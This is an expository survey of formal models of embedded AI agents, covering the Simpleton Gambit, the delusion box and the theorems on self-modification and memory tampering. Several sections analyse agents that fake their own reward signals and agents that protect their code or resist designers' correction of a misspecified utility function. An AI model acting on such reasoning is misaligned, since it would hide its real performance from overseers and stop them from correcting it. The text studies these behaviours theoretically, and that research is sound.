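*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) also derives an agent's limits from its environment. It studies continual learning, in which an agent never finishes adapting. Researchers in that field often cap an agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues consider such caps ad hoc, and instead place the agent in a finite part of an unbounded environment that simulates the agent. However large the agent is, its capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state, so it can never produce every sequence of inputs and outputs.

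They also give the agent a goal that makes this limit matter, which is to maximise its "interactivity". This is the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. An agent that repeats one action scores low because its future is simple, and one that acts at random scores low because its past doesn't help to predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest score an agent can reach depends on its capacity. In the version of the goal that they use for learning programs, an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal. This result depends on their choice of goal, since an agent that never learns can be optimal under Orseau and Ring's definition, as the following example shows.

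### A constructed example: the heart and the shield

This example is invented and does not come from Orseau and Ring's paper. The agent consists of two bits, a heart and a shield, each of which can be on or off. At every step, the environment strikes the agent with probability 1/2. A strike turns the shield off if it is on, and otherwise turns the heart off permanently. Utility is 1 while the heart is on and 0 when it is off. The steps after the start have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

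After each step the remaining weights are exactly half of what they were. If $V$ is the value of a state as seen from the start, the same state is therefore worth half as much one step later. An agent whose heart is off has $V_0 = 0$, with or without a shield. For an agent with a heart and no shield, a strike leaves nothing, while a step without a strike earns 1/2 and leads back to the same state:

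$$V_{\text{heart}} = \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V_{\text{heart}}\big) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 V_{\text{heart}}$$

so $V_{\text{heart}} = 1/3$. With both bits on, the agent earns 1/2 at the next step in either case, but a strike leaves it without a shield:

$$V_{\text{both}} = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\big) + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V_{\text{both}}\big) = \tfrac{7}{12} + \tfrac14 V_{\text{both}}$$

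and this gives $V_{\text{both}} = 7/9$.

Leuenberger's expected sum gives the same results without recursion. A heart alone survives $n$ steps with probability $1/2^n$, because it must avoid every strike. With a shield, it survives if there is at most one strike, which has probability $(n+1)/2^n$.

| Steps after the start | Weight | Probability that a heart alone is still on | Probability that a shielded heart is still on |
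|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 5/16 |

If we multiply each probability by its weight and continue the table for ever, the totals are 1/3 and 7/9.

In a model where nothing can damage the agent, the heart would stay on at every step and the value would be 1, with or without the shield. Comparing the two values therefore wouldn't show which design is better. The estimate would be further off for the unshielded agent (1 instead of 1/3), which is at greater risk of damage.

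The example also shows why the initial program needs a length limit. Suppose the agent could start with several shields and lose one at each strike. Two shields give a value of 25/27 and three give 79/81. Each extra shield divides the gap between the value and 1 by three, so a longer initial pattern is always better and there is no best one. With a limit of $\tilde l$ bits, the best pattern is a heart and $\tilde l - 1$ shields. The limit applies only to the initial program, so the agent could exceed $\tilde l$ bits if the environment later added shields.

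### A tape and a grid

Orseau and Ring offer two ways to picture the model. In one, a Turing machine with several tapes represents the whole environment, with one tape set aside for the agent and more tapes added for more agents. The machine reads and writes the agent's tape as it does any other work tape, without a special interface or outside device, and the heads on different tapes need not move in step. Hutter's picture has two machines whose work tapes are closed to each other, but here the agent is part of the internal state of a single machine.

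The other picture is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. Life takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules make it possible to build a universal computer out of cells. They also produce gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid.

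In the Game of Life example, the programmers fill in a square of cells, for instance 100 by 100 if $\tilde l$ is 10,000. This square is $\pi_1$, and the cells around it may be in any state. The utility is 1 as long as a critical part of the square keeps a particular pattern, which Orseau and Ring call the agent's "heart", and 0 otherwise. Gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial square needs some way to avoid them. Orseau and Ring expect that a large enough square might have to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently. The rules of Life are deterministic, so the uncertainty comes entirely from not knowing the states of the surrounding cells.

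They describe the best initial square as the one that maximises the expected number of steps the heart survives. This is accurate if every step up to some horizon has the same weight. If the weights fall over time, value is no longer proportional to expected survival time. A heart alone survives for one step on average and a shielded heart for three, but the ratio of their values is 3 to 7. In a more complex world, a program that was very safe for a short time could have a higher value than one with a longer expected life.

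Both pictures are thought experiments. Nobody has computed an optimal square for Life. Lewandowski and colleagues also use Life as their example, but they say they are not suggesting programming an agent in it.

### Thinking is an act, and hardware is part of the plan

In Hutter's loop the agent's calculations have no effect on the environment, but in the new model they change the contents of the block, which is part of the environment, and the rest of the environment may respond. For example, a robot that spends a minute planning its route drains some of its battery and warms its surroundings before it moves. The new model therefore drops the assumptions that computation uses none of the environment's resources and that the agent affects the environment only through its actions.

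Two programs that always make the same decisions can therefore have different values. The previous model allowed this only in an environment that inspected the agent's code. Here, the values can differ just because one program takes longer to run or uses more power.

An agent that works out the consequences of its actions must also account for that calculation, which makes the problem self-referential. Orseau and Ring think their definition avoids this difficulty because it ranks programs by their results. But Fallenstein and Soares (2014) find in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the difficulty can reappear inside a program that reasons about its successors.

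The agent's hardware is part of the environment, so the agent's actions can improve the machine it runs on. A robot might fit itself with a better fan or add memory, and $V$ would include both what it loses by doing the work and what it gains from faster computation afterwards. Hibbard holds that agents that account for their own resource limits will choose actions that increase their resources. The equation does not imply this for every agent, because adding hardware raises $V$ only when the gain exceeds the loss. A program that already does as well as the environment allows would gain nothing from more hardware.

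Orseau and Ring say that AIXI, its time-bounded version and the Gödel machine, as currently defined, can neither predict nor control such effects. Their claim about the Gödel machine needs the same qualification as their claim about changes to the code.

### Who makes the choices?

The two-bit agent decides nothing, because whoever set its bits chose the shield and the environment did everything from then on. Orseau and Ring say the same of every space-time-embedded agent, however clever. When a robot weighs two routes and takes the left one, the environment has computed that outcome from the bits in the robot's memory. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define $\pi_1$, such as the programmers, make a genuine choice.

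They then weaken this conclusion by noting that the programmers also belong to the environment, whose initial conditions produced them and, through them, the agent. The argument that the robot has no choice therefore applies to the programmers too. The conclusion seems better treated as a point about where the maximum appears in the definition, which compares alternatives only for $\pi_1$. A robot that compares two routes and takes the shorter one can still be said to choose in the everyday sense.

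Because something in the environment produces the agent, we can also ask which environments would most probably have generated a given set of bits that implements an intelligent agent. Orseau and Ring leave this question unanswered, but note that it cannot be posed in Hutter's framework, where the agent simply exists from the first step. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) similarly criticizes the usual agent–environment model, calling the clear distinction between the two a strong assumption and observing that intelligent agents do not appear ready-made.

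The utility function $u$ and the weights $\gamma_t$ are part of the definition of $V$, so they determine which initial program is best. That program need not contain them, however, and examining it might not reveal the goal for which it was selected. Neither the heart nor the shield, for example, represents the rule "utility is 1 while the heart is on". A program that stores a description of $u$ and plans with it is only one candidate among many, and a fixed reflex is better if it achieves a higher $V$.

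### Where does the agent end?

At the first step the agent has a definite boundary, because $\pi_1$ is a particular set of bits. Orseau and Ring warn that this boundary may blur or vanish once the interaction begins. In Life, for example, the heart might drift away from its original square. They suggest treating the later $\pi_t$ as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function uses to assess the agent. The window could cover the entire grid, with utility increasing with the number of live cells, while $\pi_1$ was still limited to $\tilde l$ bits. Wyeth and Hutter object that a definition with so few assumptions may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

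*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives another reason why the boundary is hard to draw. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment and made of similar parts, so a large enough environment may contain other copies of it. The agent then has no single well-defined place where its inputs arrive and its outputs leave.

Lewandowski and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a single process does contain a boundary between an agent and its environment. In Life, a cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so the next state of a 10-by-10 square depends on its own 100 cells and the 44 around it. Predicting two steps ahead requires a ring two cells thick, which has 96 cells. If the ring needed for some number of steps coincides with the agent's inputs, the agent is equivalent to a policy with internal memory interacting with an environment it can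 only partly observe.

However, this boundary surrounds fixed cells. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it soon leaves a box drawn around its present position. The rules of Life do not determine which later pattern counts as the same agent, so someone has to specify this for an agent that moves in this way.

### Copies, identity and death

Orseau and Ring list what it means for such an agent to live and die as an open question. The equation has no term for death. In the example, the agent's utility is 0 from the moment the heart goes off, so it is natural to call this the agent's death. But the two bits still exist, and the same event would count as success under a utility function that rewarded the bits being off.

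The problem becomes more acute when the environment can copy agents. *The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) models an environment that can copy agents into several slots, which are roughly robot bodies, or delete them. The model extends AIXI, so each agent still exchanges actions and percepts with the environment. Orseau offers an agent a reward for an action and observes whether it accepts. If it refuses, it does not consider the recipient of the reward to be itself.

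He compares two kinds of agent that know exactly how their environment works. A copy-centred agent gives equal weight to the futures of all its direct copies. A slot-centred agent counts only the future of whichever copy occupies one particular slot. In the simplest test, the agent receives $R$ if it lets the environment move it to another body, and $R'$ if it stays where it is. The copy-centred agent moves whenever $R$ is greater than $R'$, and the slot-centred agent never moves.

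In a harder test, the environment copies the agent to the new body and deletes the original a step later. The copy receives $R$ and the original receives nothing. The slot-centred agent again refuses. The copy-centred agent accepts only if

$$R > R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor by which each step counts for less than the one before. We can recover this threshold by treating each copying as an even chance of being the copy or the original. An agent that always accepts then has a value of $V = \tfrac12(R + \gamma V)$, which is $R/(2-\gamma)$, and one that always stays has a value of $R'/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for copying must be more than 11 times the reward for staying.

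AIXI, which has to learn how its environment works, accepts as soon as $R$ exceeds $R'$, because it never expects to be the copy that is deleted. Orseau illustrates this with a story about a person who is duplicated every night while asleep. One copy wakes in a blue room and gets $100,000, and the other wakes in a red room, where it is painlessly killed. After 1,000 nights, the survivor remembers waking only in the blue room, so the deal seems safe from experience, even though 1,000 copies have been killed.

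Orseau also limited a slot-centred version of AIXI to environments of this copy-and-delete kind, without telling it which slot it was in. The agent then followed habit, continuing to copy itself if he had forced it to do so for long enough and not starting if it had never copied itself. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) contains the formal treatment. Orseau concludes that an agent's identity depends on what it predicts its future will be. His results show that different value functions lead to different choices about copying, but not which value function is right, so they give someone who shares the slot-centred agent's view of teleportation no reason to think it mistaken.

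Leuenberger replaces the yes-or-no question with a number, the weight that an agent in state $a$ should give to the utility of state $b$. He starts from the space-time-embedded value and takes each state to be a full description of a mind at one moment. With a universal prior over sequences of these states, the weight is roughly proportional to $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$, where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, as in the universal prior.

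Leuenberger would compare two of these weights to decide whether a teleporter kills its passengers. One links a traveller's state on the day before the journey to their state on the day after, and the other links two states, equally far apart in time, of someone who stayed at home. If the ratio of the first to the second is close to one, the teleporter is an acceptable way to travel, and if it is close to zero, using it amounts to suicide. He does not calculate the ratio, because $K$ is uncomputable and no good approximation exists for whole minds. The formula also gives some weight to other people's states and to the traveller's own past. It measures similarity, so someone who believes that even a perfect replica would be a different person has no reason to accept it as a measure of identity.

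## How does an agent behave when its inputs and its code can be changed?

The year before they asked which initial program is best, Orseau and Ring worked out how a planner modelled on AIXI would behave with different goals. They published the results as two companion papers in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) lets the environment read the agent's code but not change it. In the other paper, Ring and Orseau gave the agent control over its own percepts, and then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well.

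### Four goals for the same planner

All four agents use a prior $\rho$ over candidate environments. The candidates are deterministic programs, so each percept is either consistent with a candidate or rules it out. For a history $h$, $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the candidates consistent with $h$. At every step, each agent takes the action with the highest expected future utility. The agents differ only in what gives them utility and which future steps they count.

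| Agent | Utility after history $h$ | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
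| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

AIXI is the reward-seeker with the universal prior. The goal-seeker can reach its goal only once and prefers to reach it early. The prediction-seeker always guesses the percept that is most probable under $\rho$.

The knowledge-seeker's utility rises as it rules out environments. In the two-button example where the payments are certain, L starts with a weight of 1/4 and R with 1/8, so the agent's utility is −3/8. If it presses left and gets nothing, only R remains and its utility rises to −1/8. The agent therefore looks for percepts it can't predict, whereas the prediction-seeker is best off where nothing surprising happens.

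Orseau and Ring also define an informed version of each agent, which knows the true environment and serves as a standard for judging the learning agent. The informed version still uses $\rho$ to calculate predictions and knowledge, because otherwise an informed knowledge-seeker could not gain utility.

### The Simpleton Gambit

If the environment can't see an agent's code, the agent has no reason to make itself less intelligent. Even if a very simple program would collect the most reward, the agent can work out what that program would do and do the same, while keeping its own code in case circumstances change. Orseau and Ring conclude that such an agent may never need to rewrite itself.

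Imitation no longer works once the environment can read the code and base rewards on it. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a dilemma they call the Simpleton Gambit. A famous scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever, all-knowing, or immortal. The operation will also leave you as intelligent as a stone, and it has a small chance of failing.

In the formal version, the agent can replace its program with a "simpleton" that outputs action 0 at every step and never changes again. The environment checks the agent's code and, if it finds the simpleton, provides whatever the original agent was seeking. Orseau and Ring therefore need the environment to make a different offer to each agent.

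| Agent | What the simpleton would receive | Informed version | Learning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The maximum reward at every step | Accepts | Accepts once the offer is probable enough |
| Goal-seeking | The goal, which the agent can't reach otherwise | Accepts | Accepts, for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | Percepts that are easy to predict | Accepts | Unclear |
| Knowledge-seeking | Very complex percepts | Accepts | Accepts |
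| Survival | No possible offer | Refuses | Refuses |

The informed agents accept only genuine offers, because they know what the environment will do. The learning goal-seeker first tries to reach its goal without changing itself. As those attempts fail, it rules out the environments in which they would have worked. It accepts self-modification when the environment that requires it has more than half the remaining weight.

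The prediction-seeker is a harder case. A learner that predicts with $\rho$ makes only about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes in an environment $q$, however long the interaction lasts. The prediction-seeker has to know its environment well to recognise the offer, and by then it may be predicting so accurately that the operation would improve its predictions very little.

The knowledge-seeker accepts becoming a stone, even though a stone can't learn, because its utility, $-\rho(h)$, depends only on the history. Complex percepts rule out environments whether or not the program receiving them can use them. The original agent evaluates that future with its own utility function and counts it as a gain in knowledge. A person who wanted to understand the world would presumably refuse, so $-\rho(h)$ captures only part of what we mean by knowledge.

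The last row of the table describes a fifth agent, the survival agent, for comparison. Its utility is 1 while its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise, so nothing in the environment can make changing its code worthwhile.

Orseau and Ring have the impression that sufficiently complex agents accept the gambit and that simpler ones are harder to pressure. The results only weakly support this. The informed prediction-seeker accepts, as the others do, and the survival agent refuses because its utility function refers to its own code. A more direct explanation is that an agent will give up its intelligence if the environment can supply enough utility without it.

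### What counts as a mistake?

The gambit is also a problem for Hutter's test of a learning agent. He compares each of the agent's choices with what an informed agent would do after the same history, and asks whether the proportion of mistakes falls towards zero. An agent that can rewrite itself could pass by becoming a simpleton at the first step. An informed agent with the same history would have become a simpleton too, so both would output 0 for ever and the learner would never make a mistake by this measure.

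Orseau and Ring looked for a better criterion but found none without problems. They settled for an informal rule, under which an agent that modifies itself is responsible for every later mistake, judged against an informed agent that kept its code. By this rule, no reward-seeker is optimal in all environments, because one that always refuses the gambit does badly where the offer is genuine, and one that ever accepts does badly where the offer is a trick and the simpleton gets no reward while the informed agent can still earn some.

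### The delusion box

Designers can easily reward the wrong thing. If they want a robot to explore, and they reward it for moving forward without hitting obstacles, it will soon learn to drive in circles. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent is likely to find a more direct shortcut, which is to change the signals that reach it. They represent all such shortcuts with a delusion box.

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment, which they call the inner environment. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program, $d_t$. The inner environment responds to the action with a percept $o^e_t$, and the box applies the program to it before the agent receives it:

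$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At the start, the program leaves every percept unchanged. The inner environment can't read the program, and at this stage nothing can change the agent's own code.

The reward is part of the percept, so the reward-seeker can program the box to set it to 1. A learning agent doesn't know at first that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to there being a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. If it tries to use the box, its average reward is at least $P$, because it gets 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. If it makes no attempt, it gets $\bar r$ in an environment with a box and at most 1 in an environment without one:

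$$V_{\text{use}} \ge P, \qquad V_{\text{not}} \le P\bar r + (1-P)$$

Using the box is certainly better once the lower bound on the left exceeds the upper bound on the right. This happens when $P > P\bar r + 1 - P$, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

| Average reward without the box | The agent uses the box no later than when $P$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
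| 0.9 | 0.91 |

An agent that is already doing well needs to be more certain that the box exists before trying it, since it has more to lose. These figures are upper limits, because the derivation assumes that if there is no box, trying to use it earns nothing and not trying earns the maximum. If the agent instead expects $\bar r$ from ordinary behaviour whether or not the box exists, it tries the box as soon as $P$ exceeds $\bar r$. For an average reward of 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5. If a failed attempt loses no reward, any positive $P$ is enough.

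The same calculation gives the reward-seeker's threshold for the Simpleton Gambit, with $P$ as the probability that the offer is genuine.

The goal-seeker uses the box too, because its utility depends only on its observations. Suppose its goal is to receive a camera image from the top of a hill, ten steps away. Each step halves the value of reaching the goal, so walking is worth at most $2^{-10}$. Faking the image takes one step and is worth $2^{-1}$ if the box exists. If the agent assigns probability $P$ to the box existing, it chooses the box when $P \cdot 2^{-1} > 2^{-10}$, that is, when $P$ is above 1/512. In general the threshold is $2^{\,n-l}$, where $n$ is the number of percepts the agent has to fake and $l$ is the number of steps it would take to reach the goal without the box.

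The prediction-seeker can program the box to show the same image forever and then predict it perfectly. It only has to learn that the box exists. If environments with a box have a total weight of $2^{-20}$ and the true environment has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent makes about 20 mistakes while learning this, but could make about 1,000 while learning to predict the true environment.

These agents lose different amounts of information when they delude themselves. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user who can still think clearly, since it only has to overwrite the reward and can leave the rest of the percept alone. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

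### Why the knowledge-seeker mostly leaves the box alone

An agent that writes its own percepts learns nothing from them, because it already knows what they will be. Orseau told Muehlhauser that this makes knowledge different from reward, which an agent can fake.

Suppose the prior assigns half its weight to environments without a box and 1/16 to each of eight environments with a box, which differ in three yes-or-no facts about the inner environment. Using the box once rules out every environment without a box and lowers $\rho(h)$ from 1 to 1/2. Further use leaves $\rho(h)$ at 1/2. If the agent looks at the inner environment instead, each fact it discovers halves $\rho(h)$ again, to 1/4, 1/8 and then 1/16.

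Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that the knowledge-seeker won't use the box *consistently*. It may test the box as an experiment. Their argument is about the informed version, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it alone behaves as its designers intended. Their argument does not fully support this. The agent they recommend for resisting the box also accepts the Simpleton Gambit, and its utility function gives no value to anything people might want from it except the discovery of facts.

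The goal-seeker's failure also depends on how Ring and Orseau define it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that a utility function can depend on the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and that this can prevent some forms of self-delusion. In the hill example, the goal could be to receive the image without having programmed the box. The designers would then have to know which actions operate the box, which is difficult if "box" stands for every way to tamper with a sensor.

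### Noise can look like knowledge

The knowledge-seeker also has a weakness, which is that it counts random noise as knowledge. If a screen shows the result of a fair coin toss at every step, each result rules out roughly half the weight of the remaining programs, because about half predicted heads and half tails. After 20 tosses, $\rho(h)$ has fallen to about a millionth of its earlier value, but the agent can predict the next toss no better than it could the first.

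In a deterministic environment, $\rho(h)$ can't fall below the weight of the true environment, because the agent never rules that environment out. If the screen's output is truly random, $\rho(h)$ has no such lower limit, so a sufficiently far-sighted knowledge-seeker would prefer the screen to any finite set of facts about the rest of the world. The delusion box can't replace the screen, because its output follows from a program that the agent wrote.

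Orseau concedes that noise can capture the 2011 agent in this way. In 2013 he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed a version for environments that involve chance, which values percepts by how much they change its beliefs about which environment it is in. If every remaining environment gives heads a probability of 1/2, a toss leaves their weights unchanged under Bayes' rule, so the agent gains nothing by watching. If it doesn't yet know whether the coin is fair, it can still learn from the first tosses.

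### When the environment can also write the code

So far the agents risked nothing by using the delusion box, because nothing could destroy them while they used it. Ring and Orseau then place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can modify or delete it, although an outside machine still runs the code. The initial program plans for such changes by predicting which program will be running at each later step and what that program would do.

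The survival agent has some reason to explore, because the better it understands its environment, the more dangers it can avoid. But it will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose that action 1 is always safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. The agent loses one step of utility with each deletion, and after enough of them it never tries action 0 again.

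The environment might then change without the agent finding out. If action 0 later became the only protection against permanent deletion, an agent that had given it up would be deleted. Ring and Orseau adapt their argument from an earlier one about AIXI, which can stop exploring for much the same reason. The only difference is that the penalty here is losing code instead of reward.

The survival agent generally has no reason to use the delusion box, because the box can only hide signs of danger. It would use the box in an environment that modifies every agent that doesn't use it.

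### When does a reward-seeker become a survival agent?

With a delusion box, a reward-seeker can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its program is running. The only thing left to worry about is that something might change the program. Ring and Orseau argue that under certain conditions its behaviour is then identical to that of the survival agent. They assume the following:

1. The agent knows the true environment, which contains a delusion box that it can program.
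2. Only two programs can ever run. One is the agent's original code. The other is a simpleton that takes action 0, sets the box to give a reward of 0, and keeps itself in place for ever.
3. The agent can fake the reward without losing any information. The true reward and everything else it might need to know about the inner environment can reach it in the rest of the percept.
4. Both agents look the same number of steps ahead.

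The reward is 1 exactly when the original code is running, because an optimal reward-seeker would never set the box to give less, and the simpleton always gets 0. Since both agents plan over the same horizon and get utility at the same steps, they have the same optimal behaviour.

Ring and Orseau are slightly inconsistent about timing. They first define survival by the code the environment has just installed for the next step, but their equivalence argument uses the code that was running when the reward arrived. The utilities match exactly at every step only if the survival agent uses the second definition.

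The equivalence depends mostly on the condition that the simpleton sets the box to give a reward of 0. If the simpleton set it to 1, the reward-seeker would collect the maximum whichever program was running and would have no reason to protect its code. The survival agent would still protect its own. The Simpleton Gambit is such a case, so the reward-seeker accepts it and the survival agent refuses. The equivalence holds when losing the code means losing the reward. Ring and Orseau think this is a reasonable assumption about the real world, and damage to a machine would usually stop it from operating its own delusion box.

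The condition about information also matters. If faking the reward hid an approaching danger, the reward-seeker would have to choose between a certain reward now and a better chance of surviving to collect more, a trade-off the survival agent doesn't face.

Ring and Orseau extend the result from the informed agent to the learning agent without proof. They say it is reasonable to assume that the learner behaves similarly, and identically in the limit. But a learner has to discover both the box and the threats to its code, and it might stop exploring before it finds either.

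### The other agents under threat

To fake its goal, the goal-seeker has to replace its observations, but it may need those observations to stay alive. The third condition removes this conflict for the reward-seeker. Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeker either to find a safe state and then use the box for long enough to fake the goal, or to pursue the goal in the inner environment. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

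For the prediction-seeker, Ring and Orseau consider a simpleton that switches the box off. All percepts would then come directly from a complex environment, and the simpleton would make many prediction errors for a long time. The prediction-seeker therefore tries to preserve its code, much as the survival agent does. Any look at the real environment that might help it survive is also likely to cause prediction errors, but Ring and Orseau suspect that it would still find the box very attractive.

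The knowledge-seeker must survive too, because a simpleton wouldn't choose informative actions. But survival alone isn't enough, as Ring and Orseau show with a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever a percept surprises it. If a modified agent receives only predictable percepts, then surprise implies that the original code is still running. But an agent can also keep its code intact in a place where nothing unexpected happens. The surprise-seeker would have to leave such a place to gain utility, while the survival agent would have no reason to.

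Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. Some of the informal steps are riskier than others. The inequality behind the delusion box follows directly from its assumptions, although one assumption is that the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as necessary. The claims about the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker under threat are predictions of what the agents would probably do.

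### When does an agent leave its own goals alone?

Everitt and colleagues prove theorems about a narrower case, in which the agent can rewrite itself but the environment can't rewrite the agent. In their model, each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step. Learning from the history doesn't count as self-modification, because it leaves the policy unchanged.

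Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it change its own utility function by typing a command. With one line, it could set its utility to 1 no matter what happens on the board.

Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates its options. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the value $Q$ of an action. Here $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ are the utility function and policy it would have after the action, and $\pi$ is the policy it is evaluating:

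$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h_{1:t}) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_{1:t})\big]\\
Q_{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h_{1:t}) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_{1:t})\big]\\
Q_{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h_{1:t}) + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h_{1:t})\big]
\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges the whole future by its present utility function and assumes its present policy will keep making the choices. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that the modified policy will make the later choices.

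To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the chess agent receives an average reward of 0.6 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 after it stops trying. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and the agent can add the command to its next move without making that move worse.

| Agent | Value if it leaves its utility function alone | Value if it types the command |
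|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it expects a utility of 1 at every step afterwards. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't predict that its later moves will get worse, so it might type the command or accidentally damage itself in some other way. The realistic agent expects that typing the command would give it 0.6 from the next move and only 0.1 from each move after that, so it leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues note that designers who picture the agent as separate from its environment will typically build an ignorant one.

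Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally, as judged by its original utility function. Every percept has a positive probability in this model, so adopting a policy that would choose badly after some percept has a lower value than keeping the original one, and an optimal agent wouldn't do it. The guarantee covers only histories that can occur, so the agent might still adopt a policy that would choose badly in a situation it can never reach.

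The theorem gives conditions under which a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro holds. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self also pursues them. Hibbard had already proved a weaker result, that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Other optimal policies could still make harmful changes, but Everitt and colleagues show that none do if the agent is realistic.

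In summary, Everitt and colleagues say that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its effects and judges the future by its current utility function. The "only if" part assumes that utility functions do not depend on modifications. Without that assumption, designers could penalise any change to the code, and even an ignorant agent would then avoid typing the command that makes one. Everitt and colleagues decided against this because some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster, and it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those.

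The theorem also requires that the agent expects its percepts not to depend on how it has modified itself. The Simpleton Gambit breaks this condition because its environment reads the agent's code and responds to it. The self-modifying agents of 2011 are realistic by the definitions of Everitt and colleagues. They foresee exactly what they will become, and they accept the offer because it gives them more of what they value at the time.

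The theorem also doesn't protect against the delusion box. A realistic reward-seeker keeps its utility function, which measures the reward in its percepts, but it can maximise that function by faking the percepts. In the chess example, the agent wouldn't change its utility function, but it might still hack the chess program to report a win. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem.

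Even where the theorem applies, a stable goal isn't always desirable. If the designers try to correct a misspecified utility function, a realistic agent will resist. If they intended it to learn its goals by updating its utility function, it will prefer to stop learning and keep its initial goals. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore, because trying actions that look inferior usually lowers its expected utility.

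## How does an agent behave when its memory can be changed?

The planners of 2011 had an accurate record of everything they had done and received, even when the environment could fake their percepts or rewrite their code. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring remove this assumption but keep the agent's code safe, so that they can study changes to its memory in isolation.

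### True and counterfeit histories

In the ordinary loop, the environment adds one percept to the history at each step. When memory can be changed, the environment instead returns the agent's entire memory, a list of actions and observations that is empty at the first step. The environment may copy the old list and add the latest action and observation, or it may write something else. The agent doesn't know that its memory can be altered, so it treats the list as its real history and plans as AIXI would.

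A history is true if it meets two conditions throughout the interaction:

- At step $t$, the memory holds exactly $t-1$ pairs of actions and observations.
- Each memory begins with an exact copy of the one before it.

Any history that is not true is counterfeit. Suppose the memory reads "left, 0; right, 1" at one step and "left, 1; right, 1; left, 0" at the next. The second history has the right length, but it is counterfeit because the first observation has changed from 0 to 1. The definition covers only what happens to the record, so a misleading camera image still belongs to a true history if nothing alters it later.

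### Are these the actions I would have taken?

The agent sees only its present memory, so it can't compare that memory with an earlier version. But if the agent is deterministic, it can check the actions recorded there. For each one, it works out what it would have done given the entries before it. If that differs from the recorded action, the history has been changed.

Suppose an agent presses left first and switches buttons whenever it observes a 0, and it finds the record "left, 0; left, 1". It would have pressed the right button after the 0, so at least one entry must be false, although the agent can't tell which. An agent can therefore detect a false observation by checking its record against its policy, but only if the true observation would have led to a different action.

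One might hope that an agent with sufficiently complex behaviour would be safe, because a forger would have to reproduce its choices. Orseau and Ring show that the environment can get the agent to produce them itself:

1. For $N$ steps, the environment records everything correctly.
2. It then deletes the last $N/2$ pairs.
3. It changes the last remaining observation and starts again.

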